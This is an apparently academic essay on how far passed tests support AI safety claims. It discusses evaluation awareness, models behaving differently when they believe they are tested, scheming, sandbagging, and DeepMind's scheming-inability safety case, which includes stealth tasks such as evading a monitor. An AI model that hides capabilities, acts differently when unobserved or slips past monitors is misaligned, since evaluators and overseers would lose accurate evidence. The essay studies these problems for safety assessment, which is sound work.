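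The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a rate of about 1 in 59,000, and the rate after release was about 1 in 2,800. Anyone who relied on the simulation would have accepted the false claim that the rate was at most 1 in 10,000, although the weaker claim of at most 1 in 1,000 was true. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

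A tester could allow for such errors by assuming that the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in tests. If k is 5, the tests have to show a rate of at most 1 in 5,000 to support "at most 1 in 1,000" in use. That takes 14,978 clean trials for a severity of 0.95, compared with 2,995 if the two rates are equal. If k is 21, it takes about 62,900. This approach doesn't help with failures that occur only under conditions missing from the tests. Even a realistic simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

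### Models that recognise tests

The linking assumption is hardest to defend when a model can tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each. Suppose an assessor assigns a probability of 0.6 that a model is safe, 0.3 that it is equally unsafe in tests and in use, and 0.1 that it is unsafe only outside tests. A model that is safe or unsafe only outside tests passes all 1,000 tests, and one that is equally unsafe in both settings practically never does. Passing every test therefore raises the probability that the model is safe to 0.857, and further passes cannot raise it more. Popper's C for the claim that the model is safe stops at 0.27, well below its maximum of 0.4, and the claim's severity is zero.

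Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, thinks researchers should treat safety claims as conjectures that have to survive severe tests, and warns that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. In this example, a pass is evidence of deception, because the probability that the model is unsafe only outside tests rises from 0.1 to 0.143. But the pass also raises the probability that the model is safe by the same factor, so the odds remain six to one that it is safe rather than unsafe only outside tests.

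The weight the third possibility deserves depends partly on how well models recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records from every group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, which is a good reason to prefer simulated conversations for estimating ordinary failure rates.

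*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, selected because they worked best for that model, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that called it an evaluation. A randomly chosen evaluation scored higher than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% of the time for the weakest models and 89% for the best, Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

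Such comparisons partly measure differences between models that have nothing to do with tests. Every judge found transcripts written by Claude models more like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

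Monitoring a model's reasoning gives much lower figures. In 1.2–26.8% of cases in Williams and colleagues' alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use. A low figure doesn't show that the model is unaware, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes about its own tests, most of which prompted such remarks about as often as real use did. Even when told that their users were real, models in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15–55%.

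Recognising a test would not weaken the evidence if the model behaved the same anyway, but findings conflict on whether it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises several of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentioning a test had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often, and Schoen and colleagues found that it reduced covert actions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a related experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers weakened some internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

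These results may all be correct. Knecht and colleagues studied only awareness that a model puts into words, so a model could still behave differently in a test without mentioning it. The effect also seems to vary with what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, and recommends that evaluators report them separately. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. An assessor therefore can't correct a clean record simply by subtracting the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test.

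### Which claims survive

In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the *evaluation differential*, which is the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like those of real use. An auditor can do this without attributing knowledge to the model or explaining why its behaviour differs.

An overall average can't reveal the differential between tests and use. If one model always shows the behaviour in tests and never in use, and another shows it half the time in both, each averages 50% over equal numbers of trials in the two settings. The differential is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second.

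The effect of a differential depends on the kind of claim. A claim that the model can do something still holds, because one success in a test establishes it. A claim that the behaviour is no more common in use than in tests still holds if the tests are known to bring it out more. An estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in use becomes weaker, since the test result may narrow the range but no longer supports a single figure. A claim that the rate in use stays below some limit can be false even if the model met that limit in tests.

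In Vishwarupe and colleagues' worked example, a model schemes (covertly pursues its own aims) in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If other evidence suggests that test conditions lower the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false. Any difference above five points would make it false. The 20-point figure is assumed, so the example shows how a claim can turn out to be false despite the test results, not that any real model behaves this way.

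The nearest real case is an OpenAI and Apollo Research study of training meant to reduce scheming. After the training, models took fewer covert actions in tests, but the number rose again when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that awareness of the tests partly caused the improvement. They don't conclude that the safety claim was false, because the published results set no usable limit and a test without such reasoning still differs from real use.

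When nobody can measure the differential, they call the claim undetermined. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants and found no confirmed case of them sabotaging safety research. That is a sound report about the tests, but the stronger claim that these models don't sabotage research needs evidence that they behave the same way in a real laboratory. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

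The stronger a safety claim is, the smaller the difference between failure rates in testing and in use that would make it false. If a model passes every test, its measured failure rate is zero, so "at most 1 in 100" is false if the rate in use is more than one percentage point higher. For "at most 1 in 1,000", a difference of more than a tenth of a point is enough, and for "never fails", any difference is enough. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an encouraging result by Sheshadri and colleagues, who measured how much more often models complied with requests when they believed that someone was observing their answers. The gap was above 1% in only five of 25 models. A 1% gap hardly matters for a limit of 10%, but it is ten times the failure rate allowed by "at most 1 in 1,000".

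## Graded claims about what AI systems can and cannot do

A single break-in to a test computer proves that an AI model can do it, but even a thousand failures don't prove that it can't, because the model may only have lacked a tool, a hint or a better instruction. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Popper had noticed the same asymmetry in statements about what exists. One instance proves that a kind of thing exists, but no finite search of an unlimited world can prove that it doesn't.

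Suppose evaluators grade tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. A claim that a model has an ability is then stronger when it names a longer task, while a safety claim that the model lacks an ability is stronger when it names a shorter one. Let "can complete 16-hour tasks" mean that the model can complete at least one task of that length or longer, and "cannot complete 1-hour tasks" mean that it can complete no task of that length or longer. The first claim entails "can complete 1-hour tasks", and the second entails "cannot complete 16-hour tasks".

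If a model completes one 4-hour task but fails every longer task it attempts, the success proves the claim "can complete 4-hour tasks" and the weaker claim "can complete 1-hour tasks". It also refutes the two strongest safety claims, "cannot complete 1-hour tasks" and "cannot complete 4-hour tasks". The failures are consistent with the most modest safety claim, "cannot complete 16-hour tasks", but don't prove it.

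One success supports a claim much less when the claim specifies a high success rate. If a model succeeds at its only attempt, the claim that it succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts has a severity of 0.999, but the claim that it succeeds at least half the time has a severity of only 0.5. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise the severity of the second claim to 0.999. The type of task also matters. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but that real tasks don't come from standard sets.

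### From "did not" to "cannot"

Suppose evaluators give a model 300 attempts at exploiting flaws in software, and every attempt fails. They could report this in four ways.

| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| It did not succeed in these 300 attempts | A mistake in recording or scoring |
| It succeeds less than once in 100 such attempts | A lucky run, or attempts that were not independent |
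| It cannot succeed with the best elicitation available | An existing prompt, tool or training method that the evaluators left out or used badly |
| It cannot succeed | Any method at all, including one that nobody has found yet |

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out what a model can do. The first claim in the table is the evidence for the other three, which get stronger from top to bottom.

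In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided hypothesis test to infer a limit on the success rate from the test record. The evaluators choose a threshold p₀, run n independent trials and count the successes, k. They conclude that the true success rate is below p₀ only if k or fewer successes would be improbable at a rate of p₀. With a threshold of 1 in 100 and no successes, that probability drops below 5% at 299 trials, the same number required for a severity of 0.95.

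A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 100 trials of an evaluation. A 100-trial evaluation therefore cannot establish a success rate below 1 in 100 at the 5% level, even if the model completely lacks the capability. At that level, 100 failures establish only that the rate is below about 3%. An evaluation with 299 trials can establish a rate below 1 in 100, but only if the model fails every trial. Its power is therefore 1 for a model that never succeeds but only 0.74 for one that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average.

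Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This doesn't show that any of the models had the capability being tested, and the evaluations may still support a weaker claim with a higher threshold.

Evaluators can run fewer trials if they check the evidence after each one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares the threshold with a lower rate. If the threshold is 1 in 100 and the lower rate is 1 in 1,000, each failed attempt multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. To keep the chance of either error near 5%, the evaluators stop and accept the lower rate when the ratio reaches 19, or stop and reject it when the ratio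 falls to 1/19.

If the model never succeeds, the ratio reaches 19 after 326 attempts, and each success adds about 255 attempts to that number. A fixed-length test with the same limits on both errors needs 628 attempts and allows up to two successes. For a model whose true rate is 1 in 1,000, the sequential test needs just over 400 attempts on average, about a third fewer than the fixed-length test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. The evaluators fix the stopping rule in advance, and its error probabilities account for early stopping, so Mayo's objection to testers who keep extending an unsuccessful test doesn't apply.

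Testing for several capabilities further increases the number of trials needed for each. If evaluators test for ten capabilities and accept a 5% chance of error on each, they have a considerable chance of wrongly declaring at least one of them absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out two corrections for this problem. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. At a threshold of 1 in 100, each capability then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299.

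Even if a model's success rate is known to be low, the model may be far from unable to do the task. Someone who can easily check whether an attack worked can let the model try again. At a success rate of 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 99.3%. The policy threshold should therefore depend on how many attempts an attacker could make, and it may have to be much lower than 1 in 100 for automated attacks that cost little to run.

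### What elicitation has to show

To claim that a model cannot do something, evaluators have to consider how it would perform with other instructions, tools or training. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual argument. A red team lists the harmful strategies that users or the model itself might follow, then designs *proxy tasks* that a model should be able to do if it could carry out those strategies. The evaluators show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training on examples of how to do them).

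The argument needs three more premises. Fine-tuning must reliably bring out the ability. The model must remain incapable while it is in use, even if it learns or its developer modifies it. The red team must be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people or systems it is meant to anticipate. Clymer and colleagues think the last premise could be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to find the best *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

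They regard supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from demonstrations, as the best current method for this purpose. If a model still fails after such training, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least with the strategies demonstrated. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, is weaker evidence. The qualification about strategies matters most for very capable models because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, nobody can demonstrate attacks that no human has thought of.

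In 2024, better scaffolding overturned one negative finding within months. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presented a set of cybersecurity tests for language models, including tests of how well they could exploit flaws in the way programs handle memory. According to SC Magazine's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*, none of the models came close to passing. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than fits there.

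Google's security researchers then gave the same model better tools through Naptime, a framework that grew out of work on how a model could imitate a human security researcher's systematic approach (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). With it, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the buffer overflows on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* reports that the model's score on a harder set of memory flaws rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

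The original scores were still a correct record of the tests and a correct estimate of the success rate under the original conditions. But anyone who had cited them to claim that GPT-4 Turbo cannot reliably exploit buffer overflows was wrong, and the first tests could hardly have exposed that mistake because they didn't include the tools that made the difference. The later perfect score didn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo could attack real systems, either. Google's researchers called the model's work "admittedly rather basic" and stressed that such isolated exercises are far from independent security research.

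Barnett and Thiergart conclude from this case and others that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, similarly says that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do.

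A model's failure is stronger evidence of safety the further the model fell short. Suppose harm requires completing 16-hour tasks. If a model fails at every 1-hour task, new tools would have to increase the length of task it can complete more than sixteenfold before it became dangerous. If it already completes 8-hour tasks, doubling that length would be enough. Evaluators who want to support the modest claim that a model cannot complete 16-hour tasks should therefore test the stronger claim that it cannot complete 1-hour tasks. The difference gives them a margin for capabilities their tests failed to elicit.

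*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which the British government's AI Security Institute wrote for cyber risks, relies on this kind of margin. It focuses on the easiest dangerous actions, on the grounds that a model incapable of those is very likely to be incapable of harder ones. "Very likely" is the right strength, because a model may be good at a difficult kind of attack and bad at an easier one. The institute considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

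The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for improvement in its claim about what the system cannot do. The margin covers a year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting, plus a specified amount of further training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. Claiming that a system cannot do something even with this much improvement is stronger than claiming that it cannot do it with today's methods, but much weaker than claiming without qualification that it cannot do it.

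How well evaluators must elicit a model's abilities also depends on which threat the developer is worried about. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle do enough, because they only have to find the abilities attackers would find. Evaluators may be able to test a version without safety training, or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, but they lose that advantage if someone steals the model. A team that can elicit more than amateurs may also elicit less than a hostile state. A model acting on its own is a harder problem, because it might use its abilities better than any evaluator could, or deliberately do badly in tests (*sandbagging*).

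### When finite tests can certify a claim

Behavioural tests alone cannot establish the strongest claim in the table, even with unlimited skill at elicitation. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves a result of this kind for claims that must hold in every case, and compares such claims with claims about average performance.

Claims about averages are easier to test. If evaluators draw test cases at random from the conditions they care about, the number of cases needed for a given precision doesn't depend on how the model works internally. Estimating the average in each of m sets of conditions to within ε takes on the order of m/ε² trials if the sets don't overlap. If they do, the same trials can count toward several sets, and the number needed grows far more slowly with m.

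A claim about every case is harder to support by testing, because a model's errors may all fall on a few inputs. Suppose a task has 2^30 possible inputs, or about a billion, and a model goes wrong on 1,000 of them. Random testing will need about a million queries on average to find the first error. Wu and colleagues prove that no way of choosing queries can do much better in general, even for models in a restricted class such as Boolean circuits (networks of simple logical operations) of limited size. If a model may be wrong on M of the 2^n inputs, reliably distinguishing it from a perfect one takes on the order of 2^n/M queries.

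The proof concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the class. An assessor with evidence about how a particular model works may still consider it very likely that the model has no errors, just as engineers believe some software is free of faults. Wu and colleagues also conclude that finite tests can support such a claim only with some further structure linking the model to its tasks. Developers have little evidence of that kind for large AI models, so their tests mostly cannot support the claim that a model produces no dangerous output on any input.

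### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

The most detailed attempt to weigh the evidence for an inability claim concerns Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2025, the company published a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers examined it and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026.

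DeepMind argued that a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from its developer's, would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One was stealth at the level of the best humans, so that it could act without its overseers noticing. The other was basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own situation and the ability to use it. DeepMind then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, based on five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

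The claim that a model lacks at least one of two abilities, stealth or situational awareness, is modest and easier to support than the claim that it lacks a particular one. If the two inabilities were independent and each had a probability of 0.8, the probability that the model lacked at least one ability would be 0.96. But the safety argument also assumes that severe harm requires both abilities. As counterexamples, the reviewers cited two disasters that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. The reviewers also argued that a model without situational awareness might find the information it needed in its instructions.

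They recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities, rather than at least one of them. On the same illustrative figures, the probability that it lacks both is only 0.64. Much of the original argument's apparent strength therefore came from a premise about how harm happens, which no test of the model could support.

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

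| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on these tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The best evidence about stealth came from two tasks. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, act on it and remove the traces. In the other, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system would miss it. The reviewers would have expected a model as stealthy as the best humans to do clearly better on both. A long strategic task was less informative, since a model could fail it through poor planning. Two other tasks gave little information about stealth, partly because one measured persuasion more than concealment.

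Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it couldn't finish its work without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If each test gave a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of inability, eleven independent tests would multiply the odds of inability by 86, but three would multiply them by only 3.4.

Failing these tests is weaker evidence that a model lacks situational awareness in deployment than that it lacks the measured behaviour, because more explanations fit the wider claim. A model that lacks situational awareness would probably fail these tasks. So would one that has it but uses tools badly, or one whose awareness builds up over many sessions, which the tests did not cover. For illustration, suppose a model without the ability fails with probability 0.95. If a model with the measured behaviour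 fails with probability 0.2, the failures favour the absence of that behaviour by a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. If a model that is aware in other ways fails with probability 0.7, the ratio for the absence of that kind of awareness is only about 1.4.

Popper's measure C would also give the narrower claim a higher score, since the failures are about equally probable under both claims and the narrower one has the higher prior probability.

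The reviewers did not publish their own likelihood ratios because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and the evidence overlapped too much to be treated as independent. More exact arithmetic also would not have resolved the main disputes, which were about whether the tasks measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment. The reviewers found the exercise valuable but said its outputs were not directly useful. Withholding the numbers seems reasonable, although a range of ratios under stated assumptions could have shown readers how much each disagreement matters.

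A test of stealth has another weakness, because a model good enough at concealment could hide its ability from the evaluators, which is known as sandbagging. The reviewers pointed out that DeepMind gave no argument that its model was below that level. DeepMind had itself listed sandbagging among the possible flaws in its case, along with the risk that its tasks were too hard or too specific to provide much evidence about real sabotage.

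The reviewers held the safety case to the strict standards for a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't determine whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or meant it as research. "Weak confirmation" still means that the evidence counted in favour of the claim. The conclusion in DeepMind's argument diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the abstract called its models "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. The test results gave moderate support to a third, much narrower claim, that the model did not reliably show the relevant behaviours in these tests.

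### From "cannot rule out" to a declared threshold

OpenAI's 2026 statements about its model Astra show how a developer's claim can change as evidence accumulates. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a cyber capability level called Critical. A model reaches this level if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

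On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra met it, making Astra the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

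"Cannot rule out" means that no one has established that the model lacks the capability. It leaves open how probable the capability is. A developer that wants 99% confidence before calling a capability absent could truthfully use these words whether it thought the probability was 2% or 60%. "May meet", when backed by evidence, means there is some positive reason to expect the capability. "Meets" means that the model has it.

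It is easier to get the evidence for moving from the first statement to the last than the evidence for withdrawing the first. Enough successes on realistic targets would show that a model can do what the threshold describes. Failures would rule out the capability only if OpenAI could also show that it had tried the right tools and given the model the right access, because the threshold's definition includes both.

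## Which claim to rely on after the tests are passed

Whoever approves a system has to rely on a claim about uses that no test covered. Even a well-supported claim may be the wrong one to rely on, because the decision also depends on what happens if the claim is false. Popper described corroboration as a report on past tests that contains no forecast. This raises a more basic problem, because it isn't obvious why anyone should act on such a report.

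### Salmon's objection to Popper

The philosopher Wesley Salmon had been making this point since 1965. His *Rational Prediction* (1981) begins with a physicist on an aeroplane who told a boy that the boy's helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. A stewardess bet a miniature bottle of Scotch that it wouldn't, and lost. The prediction satisfied the boy's curiosity, tested the theory that everything loose moves backwards, and decided a bet. A prediction may serve one of these purposes but not another. For example, someone testing a theory can learn a lot from a false prediction that loses money for someone who bet on it.

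Test results describe the past, so a forecast needs a general claim as a further premise, and many general claims fit any given record. For example, 1,000 passes are consistent with both "never fails" and "passes these 1,000 tests and fails ever after". Popper would choose between surviving claims by their degree of corroboration. Salmon objected that if corroboration has no bearing on future performance, a higher degree of it is no reason to expect better forecasts, and if it does have a bearing, Popper is relying on induction, which he rejected.

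Popper answered that theories have predictive import but statements about their corroboration do not. Salmon replied that predictive import is different from predictive content. The request "No smoking, please" has no predictive content, since no statement about the future follows from it, but it may well stop people smoking in the room. Similarly, "this claim passed its tests" contains no forecast, but the instruction to act on claims that passed their tests determines which forecasts people use. Salmon wanted a reason to follow that instruction. One of his examples was the first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago, whose builders had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction or it would engulf the city.

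### What the replies cost an approver

Popper held that we should not *rely* on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is true. But since we have to act, he thought we should *prefer* the best-tested theory, and he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon pointed out that a believer in fortune cookies could argue the same way. If no method of prediction has a rational basis, then no method is more rational than consulting fortune cookies. Popper also argued that a sensible proposal has to survive criticism, and that critics will use the best-tested theories. Salmon thought this assumed what he was asking Popper to justify.

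An approver who follows Popper can name a preferred claim but can't tell the public that the tests made an accident less likely. The preferred claim may also be risky to rely on. After 1,000 passes in the running example, "at most 1 in 10,000" is the best corroborated of the graded claims, but the assessor thinks there is a 28% chance that the system fails more often than that.

John Watkins, whose reply Popper endorsed, considered an agent who must act on one of two incompatible hypotheses when practical consequences favour neither. He thought the agent should choose the better corroborated one because the agent has "nothing else to go on". Salmon answered that the agent could toss a coin, or pick the hypothesis with fewer letters. The flaws in those methods don't show that corroboration is a good one.

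Watkins's case also differs from the approver's. Graded claims are compatible, so an approver can fall back on the weaker claim without denying the stronger. The approver also has a practical reason to prefer the weaker claim, because overrating a system's safety can kill people, while underrating it usually leads to delay and expense.

Watkins later tried to show that evidence favours corroboration as the more successful policy over all of human history. *Watkins and the pragmatic problem of induction* (1989) objects that this is irrelevant because nobody has to act in the past, and that his argument about the future presupposes induction. In *How I Almost Solved the Problem of Induction* (1995), Watkins still argued that theoretical scientists should prefer the best corroborated theory because, given suitable tests, it will be deeper and wider than its rivals and possibly true. Someone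 deciding whether to license a reactor needs much stronger support than that.

David Miller, who helped to refute Popper's definition of truthlikeness, gives up what Salmon was asking for. In *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*, Miller (2007) holds that arguments can only expose mistakes and never provide supporting reasons, even weak ones. On his view, we use theories to rule actions out rather than to derive them, and if only one option remains, we take it.

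This works well for an approver when a test goes badly, because a failure rules out any plan that depends on the claim "never fails", but a clean record rules out much less. Miller compares aspirin, a well-tested headache remedy, with macaroons made of mackerel and marmalade, which nobody has tried. Under his principles, being untested is no reason to reject the macaroons, though he suspects biochemistry rules them out. Likewise, an approver who preferred a tested system to an untested one would have to find something wrong with the untested one.

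Miller has more trouble with claims about rates. Suppose trials show that aspirin cures 99% of headaches and macaroons cure 2%. Today's headache may be among the 2% that macaroons cure, and neither figure entails what will happen today. Miller tentatively uses insurance to explain why prudent people still assume the more frequent outcome. A traveller who insures a suitcase can plan as if it will arrive, because the insurer pays if it doesn't. Insuring against the rarer outcome is cheaper, so prudent people buy that insurance and assume the more frequent one. Miller admits to "grave doubts" about this explanation. It is even less convincing for safety systems, because compensation can't undo a death.

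His essay *Induction* treats the practical problem as solved if the agent may accept some universal generalisations as true. Someone who accepts "never fails" can deduce that the next use will succeed, which nobody can deduce from "at most 1 in 1,000". But the solution then works only for the strongest claim, which an approver is least justified in accepting after 1,000 passes.

Other Popperians have disagreed about practice. Elie Zahar complained that Popper would not admit that technology, unlike theoretical science, needs a notion of reliability. Miller, in *Machine Guessing*, thinks Zahar misread Popper by assuming that rationality requires justification. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, argues that Popper should have said only that we *may* act on the best-tested theory. Scientists act against that theory when they try to refute it, and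 sometimes they succeed, as Galileo did when he built a telescope that the best optics of his day ruled out. Frederick's answer is more consistent than Popper's, but a regulator who accepted it could not call an operator irrational for ignoring the best-tested claim.

Miller concedes that his school has no well-developed account of practical decisions. His most useful advice to an approver is about the plan rather than the claim. A false conjecture usually does little harm because we can drop it, but some practical mistakes are irreversible. So he recommends bold theories and cautious actions, preferably actions whose unwanted effects we can undo.

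### Content against the risk of error

Other philosophers kept probability and looked for a way to reward content as well. Sprenger cites Carl Hempel, Isaac Levi and Franz Huber for the view that a good theory should both predict the evidence well and be informative.

Hempel treated accepting a claim as a bet whose payoff he called epistemic utility. If the claim is true, the assessor gains an amount equal to its content, and if it is false, the assessor loses the same amount. With content measured as 1 − P(h), the expected gain is

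(1 − P(h)) × P(h|e) − (1 − P(h)) × (1 − P(h|e)) = (1 − P(h)) × (2P(h|e) − 1)

Levi let the assessor decide how much error to risk for the sake of content. With the prior probability as the measure of how little a claim says, his rule gives each claim the score

P(h|e) − q × P(h)

where q, the assessor's boldness, lies between 0 and 1. The table applies both rules after 1,000 passes.

| Claim | Content | Posterior | Hempel | Levi, q = 0.5 | Levi, q = 1 |
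|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 0.9 | 0.256 | −0.44 | 0.206 | 0.156 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.718 | 0.31 | 0.568 | 0.418 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.99996 | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| At most 1 in 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

On Hempel's measure, a claim with any content has a positive value whenever it is more probable than not, but the assessor should not accept every such claim, because they may not all be true together. In the running example, the rate must be zero, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The claim that it is not zero has a probability of 0.744, and the claims that it is not 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 1,000 and not 1 in 100 have probabilities of 0.538, 0.718 and 0.99996. All four claims have positive values, but one of them must be false. The assessor should therefore accept only the claim with the highest value, which is "at most 1 in 1,000" until about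 1,400 passes, then "at most 1 in 10,000" until about 27,700, and "never fails" after that.

Under Levi's rule, a bold assessor with q = 1 ranks the claims by the difference measure and chooses "at most 1 in 10,000", while one with q = 0.5 chooses "at most 1 in 1,000". The rule excludes a failure rate when its posterior probability is less than q times its prior. The two claims differ only on whether they allow a rate of 1 in 1,000, whose posterior is 94% of its prior, so the choice changes at about q = 0.94. The rule does not yet select "never fails" at any permitted value of q, because the tests made a rate of 1 in 10,000 more probable. Even at q = 1, selecting "never fails" would take about 20,800 passes.

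On Levi's rule, a true claim scores 1 − qP(h), which is never below zero, and a false claim scores −qP(h), which is never above zero. So a false claim can't score higher than a true one, though it can on some measures of truthlikeness. Which claim comes out ahead depends on how content is measured. If excluding any of the four rates is equally informative, q multiplies the fraction of rates a claim allows, and "at most 1 in 1,000" stays ahead even at q = 1, with 0.25 against 0.22.

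Huber weighs a claim's informativeness against its plausibility. He requires that a more informative claim rank higher whenever it is only slightly less plausible. Ranking claims by posterior probability alone violates this requirement. After 100,000 passes, it places "never fails" below "at most 1 in 10,000", even though "never fails" is only 0.00009 less probable and has 0.2 more content. One simple way to meet the requirement is to rank claims by the sum of their posterior probability and content, which gives the same order as Levi's rule at q = 1. Huber doesn't specify how much plausibility an assessor should give up for a given amount of content.

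None of these scores would change if the system controlled a nuclear reactor instead of a coffee machine, so an approver needs another calculation.

### The cost of a wrong approval

Suppose approving a dangerous system costs A and needlessly delaying an acceptable one costs D, while the right decision costs nothing. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, approval has an expected cost of p × A and delay has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Approval is better when

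p × A < (1 − p) × D

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × A, and writing L for the loss ratio A/D, gives

p / (1 − p) < 1/L

If wrongly approving the system would do 1,000 times as much harm as needlessly delaying it, the odds that it is dangerous have to be below 1 in 1,000 to justify approval.

| Failure rates that count as dangerous | Odds of danger after 1,000 passes | Approve if L is below | Passes needed if L is 1,000 |
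|---|---|---|---|
| Any above zero | 2.9 | 0.34 | 76,000 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 0.39 | 2.5 | 7,330 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 0.000044 | 22,700 | 680 |

If only a perfect system is acceptable, 1,000 passes justify approval only when a needless delay would be about three times as bad as a wrong approval. If a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable, the same passes justify approval even when the stakes are very high.

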